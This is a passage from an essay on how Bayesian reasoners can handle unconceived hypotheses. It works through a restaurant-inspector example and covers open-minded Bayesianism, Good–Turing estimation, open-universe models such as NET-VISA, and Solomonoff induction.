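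Sterkenburg and de Heide prefer the silent version, partly because they can't see what the symbols in the vocal one stand for. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe τ variously as unknown, undefined, indefinite and unspecified. An unknown τ would still have a value, which would either be below 0.1 or not, but an indefinite τ might have no value. This difference determines whether the catch-all's share can ever run out. Calling τ unknown is also odd, because it is supposed to be the inspector's own degree of belief.

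### Shaving off the contaminated strips

When the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, Wenmackers and Romeijn have her shave them off from the catch-all, and its prior share divides in two:

τ = P(contaminated) + τ′

where τ′ is the share of whatever remains unthought-of. The clean and careless kitchens keep their unconditional priors. To get figures she can use, she then moves to the new list of three. If q is the prior of contamination on that list, she multiplies the old conditional priors by 1 − q, which leaves their ratio alone. Wenmackers and Romeijn give the three hypotheses equal weights, so q is one third.

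| Hypothesis | Prior on the new list | Likelihood of five positives | Posterior on the new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen | 1/3 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Careless kitchen | 1/3 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0003 |
| Contaminated strips | 1/3 | 1 | 0.9997 |

Contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen, which had seemed almost certain, even though the inspector hasn't tested another dish. Wenmackers and Romeijn want this result because it solves a puzzle that the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Scientists have often counted facts they already knew in favour of a new theory. A standard Bayesian can't do this, because she has already updated on those facts and updating on them again changes nothing. An open-minded Bayesian can go back, give the new theory the prior it would have had, and then update on the old facts.

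She can do this only in the vocal version. In the silent one she has no reserve to divide, so she picks a posterior for the new hypothesis and scales the others down to make room. She could pick 0.9997 or 0.2, and nothing requires her choice to depend on the five strips. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a mixture, in which the inspector uses the silent version while her list is stable and switches to the vocal one when somebody adds to it.

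In the vocal version, the equal weights require the catch-all's share, τ, to have been above one third, because contamination takes its prior from τ and needs (1 − τ)/2 to match each of the two old hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide give the general limit in a footnote, as 1/(N + 1) for N old hypotheses. So an inspector who uses the table has implied a minimum for the number she declined to give. If she had reserved one part in a thousand, she could have reached at most the 0.86 of the earlier calculation.

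She also has to go back over her evidence, which she had thought of as five infected dishes. The new hypothesis, that the strips were contaminated, explains why five strips were positive but not why any dishes would be infected. Wenmackers and Romeijn notice this and advise keeping the raw data separate from any interpretation of it, which is easy enough in a restaurant.

### Earman's two complaints

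John Earman, who named shaving off, was not satisfied with it. Wenmackers and Romeijn report that he worried successive theories would get smaller and smaller initial probabilities, until a new one had "not much of a fighting chance".

Suppose the inspector starts with half of her probability in reserve and a quarter on each kitchen. She can give contaminated strips a quarter as well, but if she gives the next idea the same, nothing is left. If she reserved nine tenths and gave each kitchen and each new idea a twentieth, she would run out at the eighteenth idea. To make the reserve last forever, she has to give later ideas less, for instance by giving each one half of what remains. Starting from a reserve of one half, the twentieth new idea would then get a probability of about one in two million. By Shimony's standard this may be too little, and the idea would get so little only because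 it came late.

Wenmackers and Romeijn answer that the worry doesn't arise if τ has no definite value. The inspector can think of it as extremely close to one, and closer still the humbler she is. They admit that the problem returns once someone gives τ a number. But if there is no fact about how much probability the reserve holds, it is hard to see what "taking from the reserve" means. The inspector can give a new hypothesis whatever probability she likes, so the catch-all exists in name only. Sterkenburg and de Heide object on these grounds, and this freedom also causes a further problem.

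Earman also complained that shaving off doesn't describe scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically unlike anything that came before. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that the silent version describes ordinary science and the vocal version describes revolutions. This seems only partly right. Their catch-all contains every way of assigning probabilities to a fixed set of possible observations. It therefore included contaminated strips from the start, since "every strip comes out positive" is one such assignment. But a revolution can also bring in kinds of observation that nobody had a description for, and no one's catch-all includes these. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that they have not dealt with such changes, and they leave open whether anyone could specify a rich enough set of observations at the outset.

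### Which ratios should stay fixed?

Shaving off has the advantage of preserving old comparisons. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, a paper about very large statistical models, present this as one of the main benefits of Bayesian reasoning. They use Lindley's phrase "the art of extending the conversation" for adding a model and recalculating.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø turned a similar rule into a general principle, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When people become aware of new possibilities, the events they could already conceive of should keep their relative probabilities. Ordinary updating removes possibilities instead of adding them, but it also preserves the ratios among those that remain.

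The principle works less well than it seems to, as the restaurant example shows. The inspector wants to know whether the kitchen is careless. Before she thought of contamination, she treated "the kitchen is careless" and "the kitchen is careless and the strips work" as equivalent, and each was 3.2 million times as probable as its clean counterpart. Once she gives contamination a probability of 0.9997, the odds that the kitchen is careless become almost exactly even, because contaminated strips provide no evidence about the kitchen. Among the cases where the strips work, the odds are still 3.2 million to one. She had good reason to keep this second ratio and give up the first, but the principle alone doesn't tell her which to keep.

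The philosopher Anna Mahtani gives a cleaner example. You are staying in a flat that your friend Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear somebody singing in the shower. You think it is either Bob or the landlord. Bob is a tenant, so you find "a tenant is singing" exactly as probable as "Bob is singing". Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Under the principle, the ratio of Bob's probability to the landlord's must stay fixed, and so must the ratio of "a tenant" to the landlord. Bob therefore remains as probable as "a tenant", which leaves zero probability for the other tenant you have just thought of. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson describe a case more like the inspector's, in which someone suspects a partner of an affair with a friend, then realises that the two may have been meeting to plan a surprise party. The innocent explanation becomes more probable relative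 to the affair, though the person had considered both before.

Applying the rule only to the most specific hypotheses, and letting the broader descriptions follow, may not solve the problem, because Mahtani has argued that no plausible restriction gives the right results in general. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the difficulty within their own system, where each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the evidence. "Each strip has a 20% chance of turning positive" means the same before and after anyone thinks of contamination, so their rule is safe for hypotheses like that. But the inspector can't close a restaurant because of such a hypothesis, and for the claim she cares about, the ratio she relies on under the silent version can change when someone thinks of a new explanation.

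### When new hypotheses never stop coming

If an ordinary Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the true one, her predictions come to agree with those of the true hypothesis. This property is called merger with the truth. Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether an open-minded Bayesian also has this property once the true hypothesis has been added to her list.

If new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, she settles on the right probabilities, because after the last one she has a fixed list that includes the truth, and the standard theorem applies. If they keep arriving, she can fail to. This is easiest to see in the silent version, where she can give a new hypothesis any posterior she likes. Suppose a process produces a one 90% of the time and a zero 10% of the time, and that this hypothesis is already on her list. People keep proposing hypotheses on which the next digit is certain to be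 a zero. If she gives each of these a posterior of 0.2, then each time she will expect a zero with a probability of at least 0.2, so she never settles on the correct probability of 0.1.

In the mixed version, the newcomers have to divide a limited reserve of prior probability, so their shares must shrink towards nothing. Sterkenburg and de Heide's surprising result is that this shrinking is not enough to prevent the problem.

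Suppose a coin is fair, and "the coin is fair" is on the list with a prior of one half. After twenty tosses, somebody offers a hypothesis that made exactly those twenty results certain and says the next toss will probably be heads. The inspector gives it a prior of one in a thousand. Its likelihood is 1, while that of the fair coin is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The new hypothesis is therefore about two thousand times as probable as the true one, and she expects heads. Further tosses will show that it is wrong, but each one also halves the fair coin's likelihood, and before long somebody can offer another hypothesis that fits the whole record perfectly. Its prior may be half as large, but one extra toss makes up for that. In their construction, if the reserve starts at one half and each new hypothesis makes a prediction far enough from even, the tenth need only arrive more than twelve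 tosses after the ninth. Her predictions are then certain never to converge.

Earman feared that late theories would start with too little probability to compete, but here they keep getting too much. This is because a theory built to fit the data can succeed without a high prior.

The true hypothesis doesn't win in the end, even though it never loses its share of the prior, because the retroactive calculation credits new theories with predictions nobody used them to make. A theory that arrived after twenty tosses is scored as if it had predicted all twenty, though it did nothing to improve her forecasts of them. Sterkenburg and de Heide combine the forecasts she actually issued, one toss at a time, into a single probability measure. This is the measure that has to merge with the truth, and it need not contain any grain of the truth, even though each of her revised priors contains a fixed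 one.

The open-minded system has no rule for when to admit a new hypothesis, so it can't exclude an endless stream of them. Nobody would run such an inquiry on purpose, and Sterkenburg and de Heide agree that scientists normally look for new hypotheses only when the old ones fit badly. But someone who already has the true hypothesis doesn't know that it is time to stop looking.

### A repair and its price

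Sterkenburg and de Heide consider a repair that gives the inspector a limited budget of posterior probability for new hypotheses. She can give a new hypothesis any amount from the budget, up to a fixed maximum below one, but she can't reuse what she has given. This restores merger, but they regard it as a technical device because the budget doesn't correspond to anyone's belief in anything.

Their preferred version keeps the catch-all as a reserve of prior probability but changes how new hypotheses are scored on past data. A new hypothesis gets the same likelihood for those data that the reasoner's own forecasts gave them, so its posterior on arrival equals its prior on the new list. After that, it is judged by its own predictions. They took the idea from the theory of online prediction, which studies how to combine the advice of many forecasters, including some who start late. They call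 this forward-looking open-minded Bayesianism, and prove that once the true hypothesis is on the list, the reasoner's forecasts of the next observation converge to the right ones with probability one, however many false hypotheses are added later. They conjecture that the same holds for her beliefs about the whole future, but have no proof.

The drawback is that old evidence no longer favours the new hypothesis. In the restaurant, contamination would enter with a likelihood of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the five positives, the same as the inspector's own two hypotheses gave them, although it should clearly be 1. With equal weights, contamination has a probability of one third both before and after she looks at the strips, and afterwards the careless kitchen has nearly all the rest. She must order more food to tell them apart. Each further positive multiplies the odds of contamination by five, so after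 five more positives they are about 1,560 to one. Wenmackers and Romeijn disagree, since they introduced their example by saying that she would not order any more dishes and that this seemed reasonable.

The original account is more convincing for the strips. Contamination is a simple and familiar kind of failure that would have made five positives certain whether or not the inspector had thought of it, so she would be ignoring good evidence if she gave it no credit for that. The repair is plainly better for a hypothesis that somebody has tailored to twenty coin tosses, because the hypothesis's perfect fit shows only that its author had seen the data. A sufficiently careful choice of priors would distinguish these cases. There are about a million possible sequences of twenty tosses, so a hypothesis tailored to one of them deserves perhaps a millionth of the prior one would give to the whole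 family. Sterkenburg and de Heide's guarantee holds however badly the inspector chooses her priors, provided she stays within the reserve, which is why it has to be so strict about past data.

The theorem also needs the reserve to have a definite size. If τ is indefinite, or falls short of one only by an infinitesimal, there is no limit on what she can hand out, so Sterkenburg and de Heide set that part of the original proposal aside. The view therefore needs a number after all, though its attraction was to do without one. The theorem holds for any definite reserve, large or small. An inspector who reserves a tenth of her probability has the same guarantee as one who reserves nine tenths, and neither has had to ask how likely it is that her list is wrong.

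## Third view: estimate the unknown from a model of novelty

An inspector could estimate how likely her list is to omit the true cause by checking how often such lists have omitted it before. Suppose her agency keeps a log of past cases and the cause eventually established for each. If new causes keep turning up in the log, the next case may well have a new cause too. If the last fifty cases all had familiar causes, a new one is less likely. Statisticians have turned this reasoning into exact rules, and computer scientists have built working systems on similar ideas. This approach gives the catch-all a probability by assuming that the causes still unknown resemble those already found.

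### Counting what has turned up only once

The best-known rule comes from I. J. Good, who also suggested the conditional bet in the 1959 discussion. He published the rule in 1953 and credited Alan Turing. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the rule grew out of their work together at Bletchley Park, where Britain broke enemy codes during the Second World War.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* reproduces Good's abstract, which describes a random sample of animals of various species. If r of the N animals belong to one species, that species' share of the sample is r/N. Good pointed out that this is a bad estimate of its share of the population when r is small. When r is zero, the estimate gives the species zero probability, which violates Cromwell's rule.

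One can derive the Good–Turing estimate by leaving out one observation at a time. Say the inspector's log has 100 cases. She takes out the first case and checks whether its cause appears among the other 99. If it doesn't, the case would have surprised anyone who knew only those 99. She puts it back and does the same for each of the other cases. A case is a surprise exactly when its cause appears only once in the log. If 12 causes appear once, 12 of the 100 cases are surprises, and the estimated chance that the next case has a new cause is 12/100, or 0.12. With n observations and n₁ kinds that appear exactly once, the estimate is n₁/n.

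The reasoning is almost exactly right on average. Take a cause that has probability p in each case. The probability that it appears exactly once in n + 1 cases is (n + 1) × p × (1 − p)ⁿ, because its one appearance can fall in any of n + 1 places and the other n cases must miss it. Dividing by n + 1 leaves p × (1 − p)ⁿ. This is also the probability that the first n cases miss the cause and the next one has it. Adding up over all causes gives

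E[number of causes that appear once in n + 1 cases] / (n + 1) = P(the next case after n has a new cause)

where E means the average over all the logs one might have had. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, uses this identity and notes that the usual estimate is therefore off by one. A log of 100 cases gives the right answer, on average, for somebody who has seen 99. The difference matters only for very short logs. After a single observation the estimate is always 1, whatever the world is like.

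Any particular log can of course be unlucky. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee from the computer scientists McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true chance of a new kind by no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

At 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), that is 0.52 for 100 observations, 0.05 for 10,000 and 0.016 for 100,000. Typical errors are smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible population, but the inspector's 0.12 is still a rough figure.

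The estimate is also the total probability of all unseen causes, so it would be about the same whether there were a dozen with a 1% chance each or millions that were each extremely rare.

This rough estimate partly answers Barnard. If the inspector lists every cause in the log as an explicit hypothesis, 0.12 is a prior probability for "something else" that doesn't depend on her modesty. She can also use the log to estimate x, the likelihood of the evidence under "something else", by checking how often all the strips were positive in the 12 cases whose causes were new to everyone and never recurred. If it happened in three of them, she could take x to be about a quarter. Twelve cases is thin evidence. A worse problem is that the log contains only solved cases, and new causes are probably more common among unsolved ones.

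### Beliefs about kinds that nobody has named

The Good–Turing estimate needs no prior, so a Bayesian may ask what belief it could express. Zabell (1992) explains the difficulty in *Predicting the Unpredictable* by distinguishing between seeing an event one had judged impossible and seeing something whose possibility one had never considered. In the second case, there are no old beliefs for the new observation to agree or disagree with. His example is a naturalist in unfamiliar country who expects black crows and comes across a giant panda.

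The mathematician Augustus De Morgan had proposed a rule for such cases in 1838. Zabell explains it with an urn. At the start it holds one black ball and perhaps some coloured ones, each colour standing for a known species. You draw a ball at random. If it is coloured, you put it back with another of the same colour. If it is black, you put it back with a ball of an entirely new colour, which stands for a species nobody knew. Suppose that no species are known at first, so the urn starts with only the black ball. After n draws it holds n coloured balls and one black one, so the chance that the next species is new is 1/(n + 1). Giving the black ball a weight of θ (theta), where each coloured ball weighs 1, changes this to

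P(new kind after n observations) = θ / (θ + n)

A kind that has already appeared k times has a probability of k / (θ + n).

In one version of the Chinese restaurant process, people arrive one at a time at a large restaurant. When n people are already seated, the next person starts a new table with probability θ/(θ + n), where θ is a fixed positive number. Otherwise, they join an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there.

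The rule assigns probabilities only to patterns of sameness and difference, so using it doesn't require an opinion about particular kinds of thing, such as pandas. Three observations can form five patterns: all the same, all different, or any one of the three unlike the other two. With θ = 1, the probability that all three are the same is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and each of the other patterns has a probability of 1/6. The probability is the same whether the odd one out comes first, second or third. Beliefs are called exchangeable when, as here, the order of the observations doesn't affect the probabilities.

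Zabell relies on a theorem by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman. It shows that anyone with exchangeable beliefs of this kind is in effect uncertain about how common the most common species is, how common the second most common is, and so on. A person can have beliefs about these abundances before knowing what any of the species are. Kingman also derived θ/(θ + n) from a standard prior for a fixed number of species, by letting that number grow without limit while keeping the prior's total weight near θ. Zabell concludes from this that De Morgan's rule was far from arbitrary.

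The rule also avoids Earman's worry that the reserve will run out. The black ball always goes back into the urn, so there is always some probability left for a new kind, and every new kind starts with one ball. New kinds keep appearing, though less and less often. With θ = 1, one should expect about 5 kinds in the first hundred observations and about 14 in the first million.

The rule assumes that new kinds become rarer, however. Zabell mentions an earlier model by the philosopher Theo Kuipers in which the rate of new kinds doesn't fall towards zero. For a fixed θ, the chance of a new kind under the rule depends only on the number of observations. Suppose that θ = 1 and the naturalist's first hundred animals all belong to different species. This is extremely improbable under the rule, yet the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is still 1 in 101, the same as if she had seen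 a hundred crows. The Good–Turing estimate would be 1 for the hundred different species and 0 for the hundred crows.

Zabell makes a similar complaint about an older rule for a fixed list of outcomes. Suppose a die is biased towards one face and the other five are equally likely. In 100 throws, face one comes up 20 times. If the other faces came up 16 times each, face one is probably the favoured one, with a chance of about 0.2. But if face two came up 40 times, face two is the favoured one. Face one is then as likely as each of the remaining four, and since those five faces came up 60 times in total, the best estimate for face one is 0.12. The older rule gives face one the same probability in both cases because it doesn't take into account how the other outcomes are distributed, and neither does the restaurant rule with θ fixed.

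The solution is to treat θ as uncertain too, so that a run of new species raises its estimate. To match her log, the inspector would need a θ of about 13.6, since 13.6/113.6 is 0.12. She could have chosen 1 before opening the log, and she could then have used the cases to correct it only if her prior gave meaningful probability to larger values.

### Two assumptions behind the counts

The Good–Turing estimate ignores order too. Suppose all 12 one-off causes in the log turned up in the last 15 cases, perhaps because restaurants had started using a new kind of kitchen equipment. The estimate would still be 0.12, although four fifths of those recent cases had causes not seen before. The estimate is reliable when each case is like a fresh draw from the same population, but much less reliable when the population is changing or when people find the easy causes first. This is one reason estimates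 of undiscovered scientific theories are so contested.

The inspector also has to decide what counts as a new kind of cause. Detergent on a strip and residue from an earlier test could be two causes or one, "contaminated strips". If she draws finer distinctions, more causes will appear only once and the estimate will rise. If she separates cases by every detail, each cause will appear only once and the estimate will be 1. If she sorts causes only into "the kitchen" and "not the kitchen", the estimate will probably be 0. Zabell reports that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap saw that a theory of unknown kinds could be built on the relation "belongs to the same species as". Biology supplies that relation for animals, but the reasoner mostly has to supply it herself for explanations.

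*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the fraction of items that appear once to estimate how likely a model's next output is to be new. Its grouping method can put two paraphrases of one idea in separate groups, which inflates the number of items that appear once, so the paper treats its curves as upper bounds on novelty.

Looking further ahead than the next observation is harder. Good and his colleague Toulmin gave a formula in 1956 for the number of new kinds to expect if one goes on to collect t times as many observations as before:

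t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − …

Here n₂ is the number of kinds that have appeared twice, n₃ the number that have appeared three times, and so on. Suppose the inspector's log has 12 causes that appear once, 5 that appear twice and 3 that appear three times. If she doubles the log (t = 1), the first three terms are 12, −5 and 3. If she adds a hundred times as many entries as it has now (t = 100), they are 1,200, −50,000 and 3,000,000, and one case more or less in the original log could change the estimate by more than a million.

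Statisticians deal with this by damping the later terms. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a damped estimator to estimate how many theorems a language model knows but hasn't yet produced. Its experiments use samples of 100,000 and set t to 100, which means extrapolating to ten million more. The paper divides the number of items seen by the number seen plus the estimated number unseen, so a model with 600 theorems seen and an estimated 400 unseen would score 0.6. By the guarantee above, a sample of 100,000 would put the estimated chance that the next answer is new within 0.016 of the truth. A hundredfold extrapolation depends much more on the choice of damping method.

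### Worlds with an unknown number of objects

Counting works for things we can observe and sort, but often we can detect the unknown thing only through noisy signals, as with an aircraft on radar. An open-universe model is a probability model that doesn't fix in advance which objects exist or how many there are. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi, Stuart Russell and colleagues, 2005) introduced a formal language for writing such models. The paper showed that a model whose dependencies don't run in circles defines exactly one probability distribution over possible worlds, even with no limit on the number of objects in a world.

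A model in this language is a recipe for generating a world at random. Milch (2007), in *Introduction to BLOG Syntax*, starts with an urn that contains an unknown number of balls, each blue or green. Somebody draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, four times in all. The recipe goes like this:

1. Start with what certainly exists, which is two colours and four draws.
2. Choose the number of balls from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6. (This is the standard distribution for counts of independent events, and it gives every whole number some probability.)
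3. Make each ball blue or green with equal probability.
4. For each draw, pick one of the balls at random.
5. Report the ball's true colour with probability 0.8 and the other colour with probability 0.2.

Conditioning on the reported colours then gives a posterior for anything in the world, including the number of balls. Suppose all four reports are blue. If there is only one ball, the probability of four blue reports is 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 if it is blue and 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 if it is green. The two colours are equally likely, so the overall probability is the average, 0.2056. If there are two balls, both are blue with probability 1/4, both are green with probability 1/4, and there is one of each with probability 1/2, in which case each report has a 1/2 chance of being blue. Weighting these three cases by their probabilities gives about 0.134. The same method gives the likelihoods for other numbers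 of balls.

| Number of balls | Prior | Likelihood of four blue reports | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.206 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.143 |
| 6 | 0.161 | 0.086 | 0.151 |
| 8 | 0.103 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.076 | 0.034 |

(The table leaves out some rows, so the columns don't add up to one.)

The evidence favours urns with few balls, because four blue reports are less of a coincidence if they all come from the same ball. The probability that the urn holds only one ball has more than doubled. But the model also gives a probability of about 0.65 that the urn holds five or more balls, in which case the four draws must have missed at least one.

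But the number comes mostly from the second step of the recipe. The likelihood never falls below 0.0625, however many balls there are, so the four reports can favour one ball over any larger number by at most about 3.3 to one. They move the expected number of balls only from 6 to 5.6. If the modeller had set the mean to 60 instead of 6, the answer would have been close to 60.

Milch's other examples are closer to real problems. In one, an unknown number of aircraft cross an airspace. Some radar blips are false alarms, and some aircraft produce no blip at a given moment. One purpose of the model is to infer whether there are any aircraft that nobody has observed. In another, a program infers which researchers and papers a set of citations refers to. It can then calculate the probability that a named author has written a paper that none of the citations mentions.

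### Earthquakes that are on no list

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. To monitor it, an international organisation in Vienna collects signals from about 120 seismic stations around the world. Each station reports arrivals, which are moments when the ground seems to shake more than usual. As many as 90% of these are false. The organisation has to work out which earthquakes and explosions produced the rest, without knowing how many there were. Arora, Russell and Sudderth describe a Bayesian system for this in *NET-VISA*. Arora calls it an open-universe probability model in *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*.

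The system, NET-VISA, has a recipe much like the urn's. Seismic events occur at random, at about 4.6 per hour. Each has a time, place, depth and magnitude, and may send up to 14 kinds of wave to each station. The chance that a station detects a wave depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance. Each station also produces false arrivals at its own rate.

Arora and colleagues base 99.9% of the prior for an event's location on the map of past earthquakes. They spread the remaining 0.1% evenly over the Earth's surface, to allow for explosions and for earthquakes in new places. The inspector's calculation also reserved one part in a thousand, but here the model defines what the reserve predicts. An explosion in an unlikely place would send out the same kinds of waves as any other event, and we can calculate when they would reach each station.

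The program finds events by working backwards from an arrival. The direction of the wave and the angle at which it came up give a rough location. The program tries out events around that location and scores each one by dividing the probability of everything observed if the event happened by the probability if it didn't and the arrivals it would explain were only noise. It keeps events that score above one and deletes the others. Unlike the older methods, it also lowers an event's score when a station that should have picked up the event didn't.

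An event near New Zealand shows how this works when only three stations have a usable arrival. The earlier system placed the event 8 degrees from where human analysts did, and NET-VISA placed it 2 degrees away, partly because the prior was about 1,500 times higher at NET-VISA's location than at the earlier system's. But the three arrivals also favoured an event over noise so strongly that the overall ratio was nearly nine million to one. Equally good signals from a place with a prior 1,500 times lower would still have produced a ratio of about 6,000 to one, so a small reserve is enough when the evidence is this specific.

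Arora and colleagues tested NET-VISA on a week of data that they hadn't used to build it, and judged it against the analysts' final list of 832 events. The earlier system found 69.7% of these events and NET-VISA found 88.5%. NET-VISA therefore missed about 60% fewer events, without reporting more false ones. The gain was largest when all the stations lay to one side of an event, which made its position hard to determine from the data.

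The analysts' list was incomplete too. A denser national network recorded 132 events in the continental United States that week. The analysts' list had 3% of them, while NET-VISA found 14% using the same international stations. Some of its apparent false alarms were therefore real earthquakes that the analysts in Vienna had missed. Arora later reported that the program had been running at the data centre since June 2012, and that it could cut missed events there by a factor of two to three without raising the rate of false ones. It is still in development. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (2025) describes a version that covers events in rock, air and water.

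Arora and colleagues' system has the clearest record in this debate of finding things that weren't on the list. But they had two and a half months of recorded events to learn from, good theories of how waves travel, and analysts' lists to check the results against, and new earthquakes are very much like old ones.

### Facts missing from a database

Databases raise the same issue in a simpler form. A probabilistic database lists possible facts with a probability for each, and traditionally assigns zero probability to any fact that isn't listed. Grohe and Lindner (2019), in *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption*, illustrate the problem with a database of temperatures recorded by unreliable thermometers in their two offices. If no temperature between 20.2 and 20.5 °C has been recorded, the database assigns such a temperature zero probability. If one office has always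 been at least 0.1 °C cooler than the other, the database assigns zero probability both to its being 0.05 °C cooler and to its being 10 °C warmer.

In 2016, Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck proposed giving each unlisted fact a small positive probability, but only for facts about a fixed, finite set of things. Grohe and Lindner extend this to an infinite set. If the facts are independent and their probabilities add up to infinity, then with probability 1, infinitely many of them are true, and no database can hold them all. So the probabilities have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. For example, the first unlisted fact could have a probability of 0.01, and each later one half the probability of the one before it. The probabilities then add up to 0.02, and the chance that at least one unlisted fact is true is just under 2%. That chance is the catch-all's share, which the database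 breaks down by fact.

The mathematics doesn't determine which unlisted facts come early in that order, so somebody has to choose. But Grohe and Lindner do require the old probabilities to stay the same conditional on no unlisted fact being true, which is also Lindley's rule.

Such models are also hard to compute with, because a program can't go through infinitely many possible worlds. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (Ge, Juba and Nilsson, 2025) instead gives a method that reasons about whole classes of individuals at once and finds the tightest bounds on a probability that a proof of a given size can establish. Suppose a rule makes war at least 75% likely between any two rivals in a love triangle. The method can apply this rule to everyone Antony might meet, whether or not the knowledge base names them. The running time stays manageable even with infinitely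 many individuals, provided each rule mentions few enough variables and uses low enough powers of them.

### New objects of old types

All these models leave room for unknown individuals, but someone must specify beforehand what sorts of individual there could be. In *Exploring Unknown Universes in Probabilistic Relational Models*, Braun and Möller (2020) reason about an epidemic without knowing who the people are or how many there are, by putting a probability distribution over population sizes. They still explicitly assume that the model "accurately describes relations", such as how travel and treatment affect the spread of the disease.

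The grammar of Milch's language imposes the same restriction. A modeller has to declare every type of object and every property before using it. If the only declared colours are blue and green, the modeller cannot record that somebody drew a red ball from the urn. Grohe and Lindner's databases can record a new office or a temperature never seen before, but not a humidity reading if no table has a place for one.

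An unknown type causes more errors when its effects look like those of a known type. After the first waves of an earthquake, the ground goes on shaking unevenly, and the software at a station may report further arrivals. Seismologists call these coda arrivals, and they make up as many as half of all arrivals in the treaty data. Arora and colleagues found that they couldn't treat them as ordinary noise, because a coda arrival closely resembles the arrival before it. If the model has no separate category for them, the most probable explanation for many of them is another earthquake that never happened. The program then explains away the evidence that a type is missing by adding new objects of the types it already has.

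The inspector could make the same mistake. Suppose that she replaces her two hypotheses with an open-universe model in which any number of bad batches of ingredients may have reached the kitchen. Say that the model gives a probability of 1% to a bad batch that goes into all five dishes and makes every one test positive, and that otherwise five positives are as improbable as before. After five positives, the probability of a bad batch is

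0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1.6 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98

If the strips are contaminated, she is now 98% sure of a batch that doesn't exist. Her old model at least made the evidence look very improbable, which gave her a reason to be suspicious, but the more flexible model makes it look fairly ordinary.

Defenders of this view reply that one should add the missing type. Arora and colleagues gave coda arrivals their own distributions for delay, direction and strength. The analysts didn't mark coda arrivals, so the team found examples to learn from by searching the records for unexplained arrivals that came within 30 seconds of another from a similar direction. This worked, but only after people had noticed the missing type and worked out how it behaved.

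NET-VISA also has a category for arrivals that nothing else explains, in which all times and directions are equally likely. This stand-in distribution for whatever isn't an earthquake accounts for unknown causes whose effects are scattered at random, but not for coda arrivals, which follow a pattern.

The more ambitious reply is to let the model generate types as well as objects. One could use the restaurant rule for causes of false arrivals, so that each new arrival has some chance of belonging to a cause not seen before. But the model also has to specify how arrivals from a new cause are likely to behave. That requires a prior over ways of behaving, expressed in some vocabulary of delays, directions and strengths. To leave room for new vocabulary as well, one needs a prior over everything that any vocabulary could express.

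### A prior over every computable hypothesis

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed something close to this in 1964. His hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate the observations. Each gets a prior that halves with every extra bit of its length, so simple theories have the highest priors but no computable theory has a prior of zero. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present this as a compromise between Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that agrees with the observations and Occam's principle of preferring the simplest.

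On this approach, the inspector's list included contaminated strips from the start, whether or not anyone had thought of them. Suppose the shortest program for "every strip comes out positive" were 20 bits longer than the one for the careless kitchen. Contamination would then start out about a million times less probable. Each positive strip would multiply its odds relative to the careless kitchen by five, so contamination would become the more probable of the two at the ninth. Nobody would have to suspect the strips first or argue over what prior to give a hypothesis added later, because none would be added later.

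The scheme also deals with the tailored theories that caused trouble for open-minded Bayesians. A theory that fits twenty patternless coin tosses exactly has to spell them out, which adds about 20 bits to its length and lowers its prior enough to cancel the advantage of its perfect fit. Sterkenburg and de Heide had to stop new theories from getting any credit for old data, but this scheme can give them full credit because the lower prior offsets it.

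New vocabulary is also less of an obstacle. The inspector's observations could be the raw stream of numbers from a camera. A strip that turned an unheard-of colour would then be an unusual sequence. A program can contain whatever concepts help to predict the stream, even if nobody defined them beforehand.

The inspector would struggle to get an answer from it, though, because the hypotheses are programs and none is labelled "the kitchen is careless". Rathmanner and Hutter accept this because they think only the predictions matter for making decisions, not the models behind them. That may suit someone who wants to know what the next strip will show, but it is less help to someone who has to decide whether to close a restaurant and explain why.

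The priors also depend on the programming language. A program that is 20 bits longer than a rival in one language could be shorter in another. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes a program's shortest length by at most a fixed number of bits, and enough data will outweigh that difference. But if the difference were 100 bits, the inspector would need more than forty positive strips to overcome it, and she has five.

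The most serious objection is that no computer can carry out the calculation. There is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces some data, or even for telling whether a given program will ever produce anything. Rathmanner and Hutter treat the scheme as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Every practical method must leave out programs that are too long or too slow to run. The true hypothesis may be among them, and a method that spreads all its probability over the programs it can run assigns zero probability to that possibility.

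## Fourth view: do without the catch-all

The fourth view is that the inspector shouldn't add "something else" to her list of explanations, though even a list of every program that a computer can run leaves something out. "Something else" gives the evidence no definite probability, as Barnard told Savage, and Bayes' rule can't work without one.

Salmon writes that the catch-all is a hypothesis "only in a Pickwickian sense", meaning in name only, because it lumps together every theory that nobody takes seriously or that nobody has thought of.

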